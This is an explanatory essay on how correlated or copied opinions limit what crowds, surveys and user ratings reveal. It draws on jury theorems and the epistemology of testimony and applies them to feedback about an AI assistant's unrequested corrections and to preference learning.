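The same limit applies when people estimate a quantity. Suppose the company asks how many minutes an unasked correction saves on average, and users rely on one published figure. The figure differs from the truth by an error with variance s. Each user remembers or interprets it imperfectly, which adds a separate error with variance v. Both kinds of error average zero.

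When the company averages m reports, the users' separate errors partly cancel, but every report contains the same error from the source. The average therefore has variance s + v/m. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, expresses this as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{s + v/m} < \frac{1}{s}.$$

As m grows, precision approaches 1/s, the precision the company would get by reading the source itself without error. Reports after the first can still help, since a second reader may catch something that the first misread, but the amount each new report adds soon falls roughly as the inverse square of the number of reports.

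Suppose the published figure is typically off by 5 minutes (s = 25), and users typically misreport it by 10 minutes (v = 100). One report then has a typical error of 11.2 minutes. Averaging 10 reports reduces this to 5.9 minutes, and averaging 1,000 reduces it to 5.01. If 1,000 users had each relied on a separate source of the same quality, their average would typically be off by about 21 seconds.

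The limit is even lower if users misread the source in the same way, perhaps because of a confusing headline. If their reading errors have correlation g, the precision cannot exceed 1/(s + gv). When g is one half, the average of any number of reports has a typical error of at least 8.7 minutes.

The encyclopedia describes a theorem that the average of independent estimates converges to the truth as the group grows, provided that each estimate is correct on average. It calls that last condition suspect. If people rely on a published figure that is 5 minutes too high, for example, their estimates will tend to be 5 minutes too high.

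Bara tested what happens when an analyst overlooks a shared source. A language model read invented memos about fictional companies and estimated each company's revenue, which the memos reported with some error. With one report per company, a range meant to contain the true revenue 95% of the time contained it 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same memo, an analyst who treated them as independent computed a much narrower range, which contained the true revenue only 26% of the time. With 16 reports on 16 separate memos, the range still contained it 93% of the time.

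### How many independent opinions a crowd is worth

The effective number expresses this loss as a number of people. It is the number of independent opinions that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. To derive it, suppose that each of m reports has variance T and that any two have correlation r. The variance of their average follows the same formula as that of a vote share:

$$T\left[\frac{1}{m} + \frac{m-1}{m}\,r\right] = \frac{T\,[1 + (m-1)r]}{m}.$$

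The average of k independent reports has variance T/k. Setting the two equal and solving for k gives

$$k = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)r}.$$

Bara traces this expression to Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. When everyone relies on one source and makes separate reading errors, r is the source's share of the total variance, s/(s + v). In the example with the published figure, r is 0.2, so the 1,000 users provide about as much evidence as five independent ones.

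| Correlation between any two users | 100 users | 1,000 users | 10,000 users | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 50 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 91 | 500 | 909 | 1,000 |

As a crowd grows, the number of independent people it is equivalent to approaches a limit of 1/r, where r is the correlation between members. A correlation of 0.01 is too weak to notice between any two people, but it makes 1,000 of them equivalent to only 91 independent people. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) studies the precision of dependent estimates more generally and finds that the upper limits tend to be "remarkably low".

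The formula is exact for the variance of a simple average if all the reports have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation. Bara shows that if the reports' errors also follow a normal distribution, the formula is an exact measure of all the information the reports contain about the truth. Clemen and Winkler think a normal distribution should often be a reasonable approximation in practice.

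The formula can be badly wrong for majority votes. Consider again voters who copy an opinion leader, all with a competence of 0.6. If one voter in four copies, any two votes have a correlation of 1/16, so a huge crowd has an effective number of 16. About 16 independent voters would be right roughly 80% of the time, but the actual crowd is right only when the leader is, which is 60% of the time. If one in ten copies, the effective number is 100, which would give an accuracy of about 98%, but the actual crowd's accuracy approaches 100%.

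The formula fails here because it describes how much the share of correct votes varies, while the majority's accuracy depends on how often that share falls below one half. The formula was more accurate for the jury with a reading accuracy of 0.7. Any two of that jury's votes have a correlation of about 0.11, so by the formula a huge jury is equivalent to about nine independent jurors. A majority of those nine would be right 77% of the time, compared with the true limit of 80%.

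### When people bring new evidence

The cap depends on new members adding only another interpretation of the same evidence, but people can also produce new evidence. Hong and Page (2009), in *Interpreted and generated signals*, argue that independence given the truth is a reasonable starting assumption when people generate new information, but an unlikely one when they interpret information. *The Structure of Signals* traces the difference to causal structure, as Dietrich and List's model does. A separate experiment adds a new path from the truth to a vote, which reinterpreting an old experiment does not do.

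A crowd might approach certainty if every new member could run a separate experiment. But in the encyclopedia's example, where doctors each test the same patient for a virus, something in the patient's physiology might make all the tests unreliable. A thousand tests would then share an error, just as a thousand readers of one article do. The encyclopedia concludes that unlimited independent evidence may be roughly realistic where people can produce information by experiment, but that political decisions usually rest on a limited body of facts.

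Users who report on their own conversations add new evidence, but their reports still have common causes because they all use the same product. Suppose the version they used during the survey was unusually tactful, so everyone liked its corrections more than usual, and this gave their ratings a correlation of 0.01. The 1,000 users would then provide only as much information as 91 independent users. If the company instead surveyed 100 users of each of ten versions with unrelated peculiarities, each group would be equivalent to about 50 independent users. Together they would be equivalent to about 500, which is more than five times as much information from the same number of answers.

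For some questions, everyone already has all the evidence they need. The encyclopedia's example is mathematicians voting on whether a conjecture is true, which logic alone can settle. An ideal interpreter of that evidence would always be right, so missing facts do not limit the crowd's accuracy. But real people can still fall for the same tempting mistake, and on questions where they do, a larger crowd is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

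### What the article does to the survey

The article about unasked correction fits Dietrich and List's model. It had a 5/8 chance of supporting the right answer, and nine in ten readers agreed with it. If all 1,000 users had read it, their majority would be right at most 62.5% of the time, compared with 60% for a single user. The gain is small because the article was easy to interpret, so readers made few mistakes that a majority could correct.

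Now suppose that only 800 had read it, and that 780 of them said yes. The other 200 relied only on their own conversations, each with a competence of 0.6, and split 120 to 80. The total is again 900 yeses. The readers' answers still multiply the odds that correction helps people by only about 1.67. If the other 200 judged independently, their margin of 40 multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the power of 40, or about 11 million. Nearly all the evidence comes from the smaller group, although its vote was much closer.

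If those 200 had instead split 80 to 120, the survey would still have shown 860 yeses out of 1,000, but the evidence would have been more than six million to one against correction.

A majority vote of all 1,000 hides this, because 800 readers of a misleading article outvote everyone else. That majority is right about 62.5% of the time, while a majority of the 200 alone would be right more than 99% of the time. To separate the groups, the company would have to ask users what they based their answers on, but some might not remember the article or might have heard its argument from a friend.

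The figure of 11 million also depends heavily on the 200 being independent. If their answers had a correlation of just 0.05, they would be worth about 18 independent opinions. As a rough guide, a 60–40 split among 18 people multiplies the odds by about 4.

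## Whether a copied opinion adds support

The jurors in Dietrich and List's model all look at the same evidence. But many people who agree with a claim have not looked at any evidence and take the word of someone who has. Philosophers of testimony disagree about whether such agreement gives an outsider any further reason to believe the claim.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* opens with a student who cannot solve a logic problem on an exam and cheats by looking at the answers of three friends, who are about equally good at logic. Anna has answered no, while Beth and Chad have answered yes. Two against one favours yes, but if the student saw Chad copy from Beth, yes no longer seems to have any advantage. The example is about what the student should think. Whether Anna should change her mind is part of a separate dispute about how far equally good thinkers should defer to one another.

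### Followers who would agree whatever the truth

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who hears two experts disagree and cannot judge their arguments. The novice might count how many other experts side with each. Goldman doubts that this is always wise, citing a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Hearing a rumour from a second, third and fourth person likewise adds no support if they all accepted it uncritically from the same source.

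People who believe exactly what the guru believes are exactly as reliable as the guru, so we can't discount the followers just because nobody has shown them to be reliable. Goldman thinks a 1981 model by Lehrer and Wagner goes wrong because it gives some weight to anyone who does better than chance, and so counts the guru's opinion again with every new follower.

The argument for giving the followers no weight uses likelihood ratios. Let X be the event that the expert believes a hypothesis H, and Y the event that a second person believes it. By the rules of probability,

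$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not-}H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X \text{ and } H)}{P(Y \mid X \text{ and not-}H)}.$$

The last fraction, which we can call the agreement ratio, measures how much the second person's agreement adds to the evidence from the expert's opinion. If the second person blindly follows the expert, they believe H whenever the expert does, whether or not H is true. Both probabilities in the ratio are then 1, so the ratio is 1 and their agreement adds no evidence.

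Like a blind follower, someone who agrees with the expert only 80% of the time, or only 40%, adds no support if she is just as likely to agree when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector. To add support, she must be more likely to agree when the expert is right. She might form her belief independently of the expert, as a second eyewitness does. Or she might listen to the expert's reasons, look for problems the expert never considered, and agree only after finding answers to them.

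A small group can therefore outweigh a large one. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, partly because he assumes that creationists depend more on their opinion leaders. He allows that scientists who criticise one another's work are probably independent to some degree, so their numbers may add some support.

John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows nothing about how the experts influence one another may treat their opinions as independent, given the truth, until she learns otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they don't influence each other. The usual way of fitting a reward model makes Pollock's assumption about every comparison.

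By 2010, philosophers who disagreed about much else accepted some version of Goldman's principle. Adam Elga holds that people should often move towards the view of an equally good thinker who disagrees with them, while Thomas Kelly holds that someone who has judged the evidence correctly may keep their view. Yet Elga called it "completely uncontroversial" that a further opinion should change our view only to the extent that we consider it independent of those we have already counted, and Kelly wrote that "numbers mean little in the absence of independence", as Barnett reports. One of Kelly's examples is that the intellectual case for a religion gets no stronger when its adherents have more children.

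### Poor forecasters who can judge a forecaster

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, grants that going by the number of people who hold an opinion is often a bad idea, but denies that it always is. He also objects that Goldman's formal argument makes an illegitimate assumption. According to the reconstruction in Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Goldman assumes that once a novice knows an expert's opinion, a follower's agreement does not change the probability of the claim. But this probability is the confidence the novice can reasonably have in the claim, and it can change when she learns who trusts the expert. People may be bad at forecasting the weather and still be good at judging weather forecasters, an ability Coady calls meta-expertise.

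Suppose a novice thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be a good one, who is right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who is right half the time. To the novice, each forecast has a 0.7 probability of being right, so a forecast of frost has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Her neighbour knows nothing about the weather but has followed this forecaster for years. The neighbour can tell a good forecaster from a guesser 80% of the time, and repeats forecasts only from people she judges to be good. If the neighbour repeats the forecast of frost, the novice should become 80% confident that the forecaster is good. This almost doubles the likelihood ratio, to 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6, even though the neighbour has no evidence of her own about the weather.

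Goldman's algebra still holds in this example. For a novice who doesn't know how good the forecaster is, the neighbour repeats 59% of right forecasts and only 30% of wrong ones, because right forecasts come more often from good forecasters. The agreement ratio is therefore nearly 2, so the neighbour is not a non-discriminating reflector. But for someone who already knows how good the forecaster is, the neighbour is a non-discriminating reflector, because she never checks the forecast itself. Coady's objection is strongest as a point about how rarely novices know how good a forecaster is.

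This kind of support soon levels off. If a second neighbour separately vets the forecaster and repeats the forecast, the likelihood ratio rises to 7.1, and a third raises it to 8.4. It can never exceed 9, the ratio for a forecaster who is certainly good. More neighbours could establish that the forecaster is right nine times in ten, but not whether this forecast is one of the wrong ones.

Alexandra (2014), in a review of Coady's later book *What to Believe Now*, finds the appeal to meta-expertise persuasive and applies it to climate change. Suppose that most climate scientists had taken their conclusion from a few colleagues, while most of the dissenters had examined the evidence themselves. A layperson could still reasonably side with the majority, since climate scientists are good judges of whose work in their field to trust. The argument depends on their being good judges. A guru's followers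 have also chosen someone to trust, but their choice supports his claims only to the extent that they are able to judge whom to trust.

### Checking before agreeing

Jennifer Lackey attacked the principle more broadly in 2013. In their introduction to the volume that contains her argument, Christensen and Lackey (2013) describe her target as the assumption that several epistemic peers who disagree with someone count for more than one such peer only if their beliefs are independent. Epistemic peers are people who know the relevant evidence about equally well and are about equally good at assessing it.

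The principle that a dependent opinion adds no support is plausible only when the belief rests entirely on one source. Alves and Posselt explain why Lackey sets aside beliefs that rest only partly on a common source. If two experts each read the same new book and accept its claim in light of what they already know, a novice has more reason to believe the claim than if only one of them had accepted it.

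Lackey then distinguishes two kinds of complete dependence. In autonomous reliance, a person judges how reliable the source is, stays alert to reasons for doubt, and compares the claim with her other beliefs. In non-autonomous reliance, the person does none of this and accepts what she hears, much as a very young child accepts whatever its parents say.

Alves and Posselt adapt one of Lackey's cases. Two food analysts test a pizza for gluten, and Catarina finds traces while Daniel finds none. A third analyst, Abigail, was not there, but she knows and trusts Catarina and accepts her result entirely on her word. Still, Abigail would have hesitated if the result had clashed with what she knows about food testing, and she may have good evidence of Catarina's skill. By stating the result as her own view, she takes some responsibility for it. On Lackey's account, Abigail's agreement gives the person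 who ate the pizza an extra reason to believe it contained gluten.

The exam case creates a dilemma for defenders of the principle. If Chad checked Beth's answer or satisfied himself that she was good at logic, his agreement adds support even though he copied. If he copied blindly, Lackey agrees that his answer adds nothing, but she thinks this is because he formed his belief irrationally and so is not Beth's peer. A principle about peers therefore does not apply to him. She also rejects the weaker view that the less independent an opinion is, the less it adds.

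How well the second half of this argument works depends on what "peer" means. Barnett points out that people can be peers in rationality or in accuracy. Someone who copies every answer from Beth is less rational than she is but will get the same mark. Lackey explicitly defines peers by their rationality, so her argument holds under that definition. Elga defines them by accuracy, which makes the blind copier a peer whose answer adds nothing, so he still needs his principle to explain why it adds nothing.

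### Whether the agreement was predictable

Barnett replied to Lackey in 2019 with a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn judges the sex of a chick by its head movements, and millions of other people judge it by its strut. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies either one. When a chick walks by, Dawn judges it female and the millions judge it male.

An observer who knows all this should think the two answers equally likely. One of the methods has failed on this bird, and since they are equally reliable, neither is more likely to be the one that failed. The same reasoning applies without Dawn. If one person using the strut method says "male", the observer should be 90% confident that the bird is male, and should stay at 90% if a million more people using that method say the same. Although these people all think for themselves, and may each have discovered the method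 separately, their answers add nothing because anyone who knew the first could have predicted the rest.

In Barnett's account, Chad's belief is *completely dependent* on Beth's if it would be reasonable, in advance, to be certain that he would reach his belief given that she reached hers. The two beliefs together then provide only as much support as hers alone. "In advance" means setting aside what we have since learned about Chad's answer, because knowing it would make any answer look predictable. If Chad always writes the opposite of Beth's answer, his belief is also completely dependent on hers.

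Chad's belief is *completely independent* of Beth's if, in advance, the two beliefs are conditionally independent both given that the claim is true and given that it is false. Most pairs of people fall somewhere between the two definitions. For example, Beth and Chad might never copy each other, but their beliefs might have a common cause in a teacher who explains some topics better than others.

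Both definitions depend on what the observer knows, and Barnett uses this to explain Lackey's cases. If Chad double-checks answers and sometimes corrects them, the student could not have been certain that he would agree with Beth, so his agreement adds support. If the student knows that Chad always double-checks but never changes anything, his agreement was certain and adds no support.

Vetting works similarly. If the student knows that Chad copies only from people he trusts, but not whether he trusts Beth, a matching answer shows that he trusts her, which makes her answer more credible. If the student already knows that Chad trusts her, the match adds nothing. His trust is still a reason to believe Beth, but it would be just as good a reason if he had never copied her answer.

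In these cases Lackey and Barnett would usually recommend about the same confidence, but for different reasons. Lackey asks whether the copier exercised rational agency, while Barnett asks whether the observer could have foreseen the result. The chick-sexers all exercise plenty of agency, yet those after the first add no support. Conversely, a clerk who copies dates into a form without thinking adds some support to each date the form accepts, if it rejects impossible ones such as 31 June.

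Barnett's principle is safe partly because it is so weak. If an observer can already predict an opinion with certainty, the observer learns nothing from hearing it. Lackey had argued that no account of dependence makes the principle true, and Barnett found one that does, but few people are that predictable. An opinion can also add nothing without being completely dependent, as another of Barnett's cases shows. Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. If Beth is right five times in six, Chad is right 72% of the time, and nobody can predict his answer with certainty. But someone who has seen Beth's answer learns from Chad's only whether he rolled a six. Goldman's test already covers this case, because Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong.

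A group can also make an individual's opinion redundant. Suppose Dawn asks three friends who have worked independently and adopts the answer that most of them gave. If each friend is right five times in six, Dawn is right 93% of the time, more often than any of them. Her answer is therefore the best single answer to have, but it adds nothing for someone who already has the other three. The same is true of a user who reads a product's reviews and repeats the majority opinion.

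### How much a checking copier adds

*Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* notes that in a related debate about whether numbers matter when philosophers disagree, neither side had estimated how much harm dependence does. The estimate is simple when there is a single copier.

Suppose that Beth is right five times in six, and that yes and no were equally likely before anyone answered. Her answer then has odds of 5 to 1 in its favour. Chad copies it but catches and corrects half of her mistakes, and he never spoils a right answer. He agrees with her whenever she is right and half the time when she is wrong, so the agreement ratio is 1 divided by ½, which is 2. When their answers match, the odds are

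$$\frac{5/6 \times 1}{1/6 \times 1/2} = \frac{5/6}{1/12} = 10,$$

which is a probability of 10/11, or about 91%. Chad's agreement has raised the student's confidence from 83% to 91%. Had he worked independently with the same competence as Beth, it would have multiplied the odds by five instead of two, and confidence would have reached 96%, the figure that Barnett gives for independent agreement.

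The table compares several versions of Chad. In each, Beth is right five times in six.

| What Chad does | Agrees if Beth is right | Agrees if Beth is wrong | Confidence when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies blindly | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Copies, or writes the opposite if he rolls a six | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| Copies half the time at random, otherwise works alone | 92% | 58% | 89% |
| Copies, but catches half of her mistakes | 100% | 50% | 91% |
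| Works alone | 83% | 17% | 96% |
| Never makes a mistake where she does | 80% | 0% | 100% |

The last row comes from one of Barnett's cases, in which two people are each right five times in six but never wrong together. Suppose half of the questions concern dates and half concern arithmetic, and Beth makes mistakes only on dates and Chad only on arithmetic. They disagree on a third of the questions, and whenever they agree, both are right. Their answers are not independent, because when one is wrong the other must be right. Yet their agreement gives more support than agreement between two equally accurate, independent people would. Lackey was right that support does not simply increase with independence, although cases like this one show it for a different reason from hers.

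The Chad who catches half of Beth's mistakes is right 11 times in 12, more often than she is. Someone who saw only his answer should be 91.7% confident in it. Learning that Beth wrote the same thing lowers that slightly, to 90.9%, because it rules out the possibility that Chad corrected her, and his corrections are always right. If he also replaced one in ten of her right answers with a wrong one, the agreement ratio would fall to 1.8. If he replaced half of them, it would fall to 1, and his agreement would add no more support than a blind copy.

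Further copiers add support only if they can catch mistakes that earlier copiers would miss. Suppose five people copy directly from Beth, and each has an independent 50% chance of catching any mistake. Each one who agrees with her doubles the odds that she is right, so agreement from all five raises the odds from 5:1 to 160:1. If instead anyone would notice half of her mistakes and nobody in the class would notice the other half, the first copier's agreement raises the odds to 10:1 and the other four add nothing.

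People often agree because one of them persuaded another. If Beth convinces Chad with an argument, Barnett would again have us compare how likely she was to convince him with a good argument and with a bad one. If Beth is so charismatic that Chad would have accepted either, his agreement adds little support.

### What independence between experts is good for

Goldman and Barnett start from opinions that people have already formed. A related question is how experts should form theirs if others will rely on their agreement. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (2020), Dellsén argued that it is valuable for experts not to adopt one another's conclusions, though they may still learn from one another's evidence and arguments if they assess these for themselves.

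Dellsén applies the ideal to what people say in their role as experts, which can differ from what they believe. Experts can therefore still change their minds because of a colleague's opinion, which is often a good reason to do so. For example, a doctor giving a second opinion can report the diagnosis she would reach from the symptoms and test results alone, even if the first doctor's diagnosis affects what she privately believes. Dellsén claims that, other things being equal, agreement among experts is a more reliable guide to the truth when they work this way.

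Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, agrees that autonomy is valuable but finds a flaw in Dellsén's proof. The proof compares two groups whose members are individually just as likely to accept a hypothesis. In one group, the members' decisions depend more on one another, so that group agrees more often. Dellsén assumes that both groups are equally likely to agree on the hypothesis when it is true. All of the dependent group's extra agreement must then occur when the hypothesis is false, which makes its agreement less reliable. If Dellsén had instead assumed that both groups are equally likely to agree on the hypothesis when it is false, the dependent group's agreement would be more reliable.

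Suppose a hypothesis is as likely to be true as false, and each expert accepts it 60% of the time if it is true and 40% of the time if it is false. Two independent experts both accept it 36% of the time when it is true and 16% when it is false, so their agreement makes it 69% likely to be true. Now suppose the experts are dependent, and their overall rate of joint acceptance rises from 26% to 31%. If all the extra agreement is on false hypotheses, as Dellsén assumes, they both accept the hypothesis 36% of the time when it is true and 26% when it is false, and their agreement makes it only 58% likely. If all the extra agreement is on true hypotheses, the rates are 46% and 16%, and their agreement makes it 74% likely.

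Dependence between opinions could well help, as in an example from Wright. Two experts, Iris and Jill, can each rule out some of the alternatives to a hypothesis, but not enough to accept it. Jill then explains why another alternative fails, using facts that Iris knew but had not put together. Both now accept the hypothesis, so their opinions have become more dependent, but Iris has not deferred to anyone.

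Wright's case for autonomy begins with the claim that a group is less likely to accept a hypothesis in error if it examines it from more critical viewpoints, a process Wright calls critical triangulation. When Iris accepts a claim on Jill's word, the group loses whatever Iris's particular skills would have contributed. But autonomy is not enough if the experts are all alike, because ten identical experts who decide autonomously have in effect checked the same evidence ten times, much like Barnett's millions who watch the strut. An organisation that wants its experts' agreement to support a claim should therefore also choose people whose skills differ.

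### An upvote, a repost and a scripted message

Suppose a user writes on a company's forum that the assistant's unrequested corrections often rely on out-of-date sources. This is a factual claim, and other people can support it in several ways.

Some users upvote the post after reading it. Their votes add support if readers are more likely to upvote the claim when it is true, perhaps because some of them have seen such corrections themselves. Suppose that 30% of readers would upvote it if it were true and 20% if it were false, and that they judge independently. Each upvote then multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 1.5, and each reader who doesn't vote multiplies them by 0.7/0.8, or 0.875. So 25 upvotes from 83 readers multiply the odds by about 11, but 25 upvotes from 125 readers divide them by about 25. A company that records votes but not views can't distinguish these cases. And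 if readers can't tell whether sources are out of date, even a vote cast after careful reading leaves the odds unchanged.

A repost may involve less checking. A user who reposts everything from a favourite author is one of Goldman's blind followers. A user who reposts only from authors she has found reliable is more like the neighbour with the weather forecast, because she vouches for the author but not for the claim itself.

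Coady is more hopeful about claims that spread in this way. According to Alexandra, he argues that a rumour usually becomes more credible as it travels, because people tend not to pass on what they find implausible. Alexandra objects that what people find plausible depends on what they already believe, so in a group that shares a false belief, false rumours that fit the belief will spread. Rumours at work do tend to be accurate and to become more accurate over time, but colleagues have a stake in getting the facts right, some of them are likely to know something relevant, and they know who is unreliable. People who repost claims from strangers may have none of these advantages.

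Reposts can count for or against a claim. If people repost 10% of the true claims they see and 5% of the false ones, each repost doubles the odds that a claim is true. If people instead repost false claims twice as often as true ones because false claims are more surprising, each repost halves those odds.

Finally, a campaign group might ask its 10,000 members to send the company a ready-made message about out-of-date sources. If the members send whatever the group asks, the company could have predicted the messages, so they add no more support to the group's own opinion than messages from Sybil accounts would. But real members can decline, and might if the message contradicted their experience. If about 3,000 members usually respond to such requests and only 1,000 do this time, the low turnout may be evidence against the claim, even though the company has received 1,000 messages in favour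 of it.

Barnett stresses that dependence is a property of particular opinions, not of people. In one of his examples, Chad copies Beth's answer when her notes show that she is very confident, and works the problem out himself when she is less sure. His agreement adds support only on the problems he worked out himself. Similarly, a member of the campaign may send the ready-made message and add that the assistant "corrected" her train time using last year's timetable. The company could not have predicted that sentence, and it is new evidence about the sources.

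## The case for reading user input as wants and expectations

The campaign's members made a factual claim about out-of-date sources, and most of their messages gave the company no new reason to believe it. Suppose they had instead asked for a switch to turn off unrequested corrections. All 1,000 might have got the idea from one newsletter, but if each now wants the switch, 1,000 people want it.

On one view, most user input resembles the request for a switch. People who rate an answer or fill in a survey are saying what they want, and the company's task is to weigh their claims fairly. Whether they came to their wants independently matters much less. The table applies this view to ten yes answers in the survey about correcting mistakes, on the assumption that everyone who says yes also wants corrections. The figures for the users' competence and the article they read are the same as before.

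| Source of the ten yes answers | Likelihood ratio that corrections help people | People who want corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent users | 58 | 10 |
| Ten readers of one article | 1.67 | 10 |
| Ten accounts of one user | 1.5 | 1 |

Democratic theorists disagree in a similar way about what a vote expresses. *Democratic Theory and the Public Interest* (Estlund, Waldron and colleagues, 1989) contrasts a preference conception, in which a vote expresses what the voter prefers, with an epistemic conception, in which it states a judgment that can be true or false. Condorcet proved a result relevant to each. His jury theorem concerns judgments, and his voting paradox shows that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. McMurray adds that voting favours large groups over small ones when interests conflict, but can pool people's information when they share an interest.

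*The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* rejects the preference conception. It finds none of six senses of "preference" suitable for democratic theory and treats votes as statements about the common interest. But this argument is about the nature of democratic voting. A company can simply ask users which of two answers they prefer, because it is not holding an election.

### Who is in the count

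To learn what share of its users want corrections, the company needs a representative sample. Suppose an article has raised that share from 40% to 70%. A random sample of 1,000 users will come within about three percentage points of 70% 95% of the time, even if every user read the article. The article changed the share the company is measuring but did not make the measurement less precise.

A biased sample does much more damage. If 40% of users want corrections and those users are three times as likely to answer the survey, two thirds of the answers will be yes, even if a million people answer.

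The people who supply most training data are rarely a random sample of any population. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics (2026)* points out that a reward model trained on the pooled labels of unrepresentative contractors does not capture society's preferences. Even a perfect sample of users may leave out other people whose views should count. Freedman (2026) argues in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that a panel judging an AI system's decisions should represent the people those decisions affect. For example, if an assistant leaves a wrong date in a speech, the error also affects the audience, whom a survey of users would not cover.

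### Whether value questions have correct answers

Applying a jury theorem to a question requires assuming that the question has a correct answer. *Stanford University's Voting Theory and Fair Division* quotes the philosopher Joshua Cohen's 1986 account of the epistemic reading. On this account, there must be a standard of correctness that does not depend on the votes, and voters must express beliefs about what meets it, adjusting those beliefs partly in light of what others believe.

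Sceptics doubt that many questions about values have a standard of correctness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some deny that there are any normative facts that make a political or moral decision correct. Their view is easiest to defend for judgments of taste. If 900 users like an assistant's joke, their approval may show only what those users like.

According to the encyclopedia, jury theorems need less than the sceptics suppose. They can use a standard of correctness that a society has constructed for itself, provided that it existed before the vote and does not depend on who votes, how they discuss the question or how the votes are combined. For example, the company could announce that the better default is the one that leaves users with fewer false beliefs after a month. Users' opinions about the default would then be right or wrong, and shared evidence would limit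 what a majority of them could show.

This reply works, but it moves the disagreement from the default to the company's standard. A vote can indicate which default meets that standard, but not whether the company chose the right standard. People who argue about the default are often arguing about the standard, since some would accept a few more false beliefs in return for fewer interruptions. The company also can't define the correct default as whatever the majority picks, because the majority would then be right by definition and its size wouldn't be evidence that it was right.

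The encyclopedia suggests that the real problem in politics is often an ambiguous question. In a presidential election, the question could be who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy citizens' preferences. The question "Should the assistant correct mistakes?" is ambiguous in the same way.

In the 1989 exchange, Estlund raises a difficulty for any standard built from people's interests. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a few modest conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and having no dictator. This result, usually treated as a problem for voting, also applies to the common interest if that interest is some function of what is good for each person. Some populations may then have no common interest. Estlund suggests that people whose interests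 conflict this badly may not form a political community, in which case a theory of the common good need not cover them.

### When each person judges their own interest

People can also vote on a question that has a different correct answer for each of them, namely which option is better for the voter. Nicholas Miller proposed a jury theorem for this case in 1986, and Christian List and Kai Spiekermann developed the idea in 2016. Let q be the share of people whom an option serves better than its rival, and let p be the probability that a person judges their own interest correctly. The expected share of votes for the option is

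$$qp + (1-q)(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

The first term counts people who rightly vote for the option, and the second counts people who vote for it by mistake. When p is above one half, their sum is above one half exactly when q is. So if q is above one half and people's mistakes are independent, a large enough crowd will almost certainly choose the option that serves the majority, even though nobody was trying to find out which option that was.

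A majority vote needs more users to be reliable when each user judges their own interest than when all users judge a single fact, as in Condorcet's theorem. If corrections serve 60% of users and each user judges their own interest correctly 60% of the time, only 52% of votes are expected to favour corrections. A majority vote of 1,000 users is then right about 90% of the time, and a vote of 10,000 is almost always right. If 1,000 equally competent users all judged a single fact, their majority would almost never be wrong.

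The formula also gives a reason to doubt a result of 900 yeses out of 1,000. If users are right about their own interests 60% of the time (a competence of 0.6), only about 600 would say yes even if corrections served all of them. For 900 to say yes, users must be right at least 90% of the time, or something must have pushed their answers the same way.

Shared sources matter again if people can be mistaken about what is good for them. An article might convince most users that corrections will save them time when they won't, and counting the users who want corrections would then no longer show what serves them. People are likely to be most competent to judge where they feel the effects directly. In a passage that Waldron quotes in the 1989 exchange, Condorcet thought that a poorly informed assembly should decide only on matters such as security, liberty and property, where personal interest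 can inform everyone's judgment.

A majority of this kind shows that an option serves more people than its rival, but not how much anyone gains or loses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical assistant that helps students apply to college and learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer other content, so the assistant learns to leave the grant out. If 80 of every 100 users each lose one unit of benefit from hearing about the grant and the other 20 each gain 20 units, the vote is 80 to 20 against mentioning it, even though mentioning it would produce a net gain of 320 units.

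The encyclopedia offers an alternative standard, under which the best option has the highest sum of individual values, and notes that a theorem by Pivato can serve as a jury theorem for it. Under either standard, new voters can change the correct answer as well as help to find it. If the college assistant attracted many more low-income students, for example, mentioning the grant might come to serve the majority's interest.

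Trouble also arises when some people vote on their own interest and others on the common good. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) describes an example by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff. Option A serves 40% of voters, option B serves the other 60%, and only 20% of people in each group think A is in the common good. If the first group votes on its own interest and the second on the common good, A gets all of the first group's votes and a fifth of the second's, or 52% in total. A wins even though it serves a minority and 80% of people don't think it is in the common good.

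Estlund reads Rousseau's hostility to factions as a complaint of this kind. Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld had interpreted it as a worry that people who vote in blocs reduce the effective number of voters. Estlund replies that the larger problem is that members of a faction are answering a different question from everyone else, about what is good for the faction. It is fine to ask people that question, as long as everyone gets the same one. A company could ask users separately whether corrections would be good for them personally and for people in general.

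### What preference learning does when users disagree

The Borda count is a voting rule that gives an option one point for every option a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that standard preference learning follows this rule when users disagree, even if no one intended it to. For example, an assistant could by default correct every mistake (A), only serious ones (B), or none (C). Suppose sixty users rank these defaults A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A.

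| Default | Points from the 60 | Points from the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: every mistake | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| B: serious mistakes only | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| C: none | 0 | 40 | 40 |

B wins, even though 60% of users prefer A to B and 60% prefer A to C.

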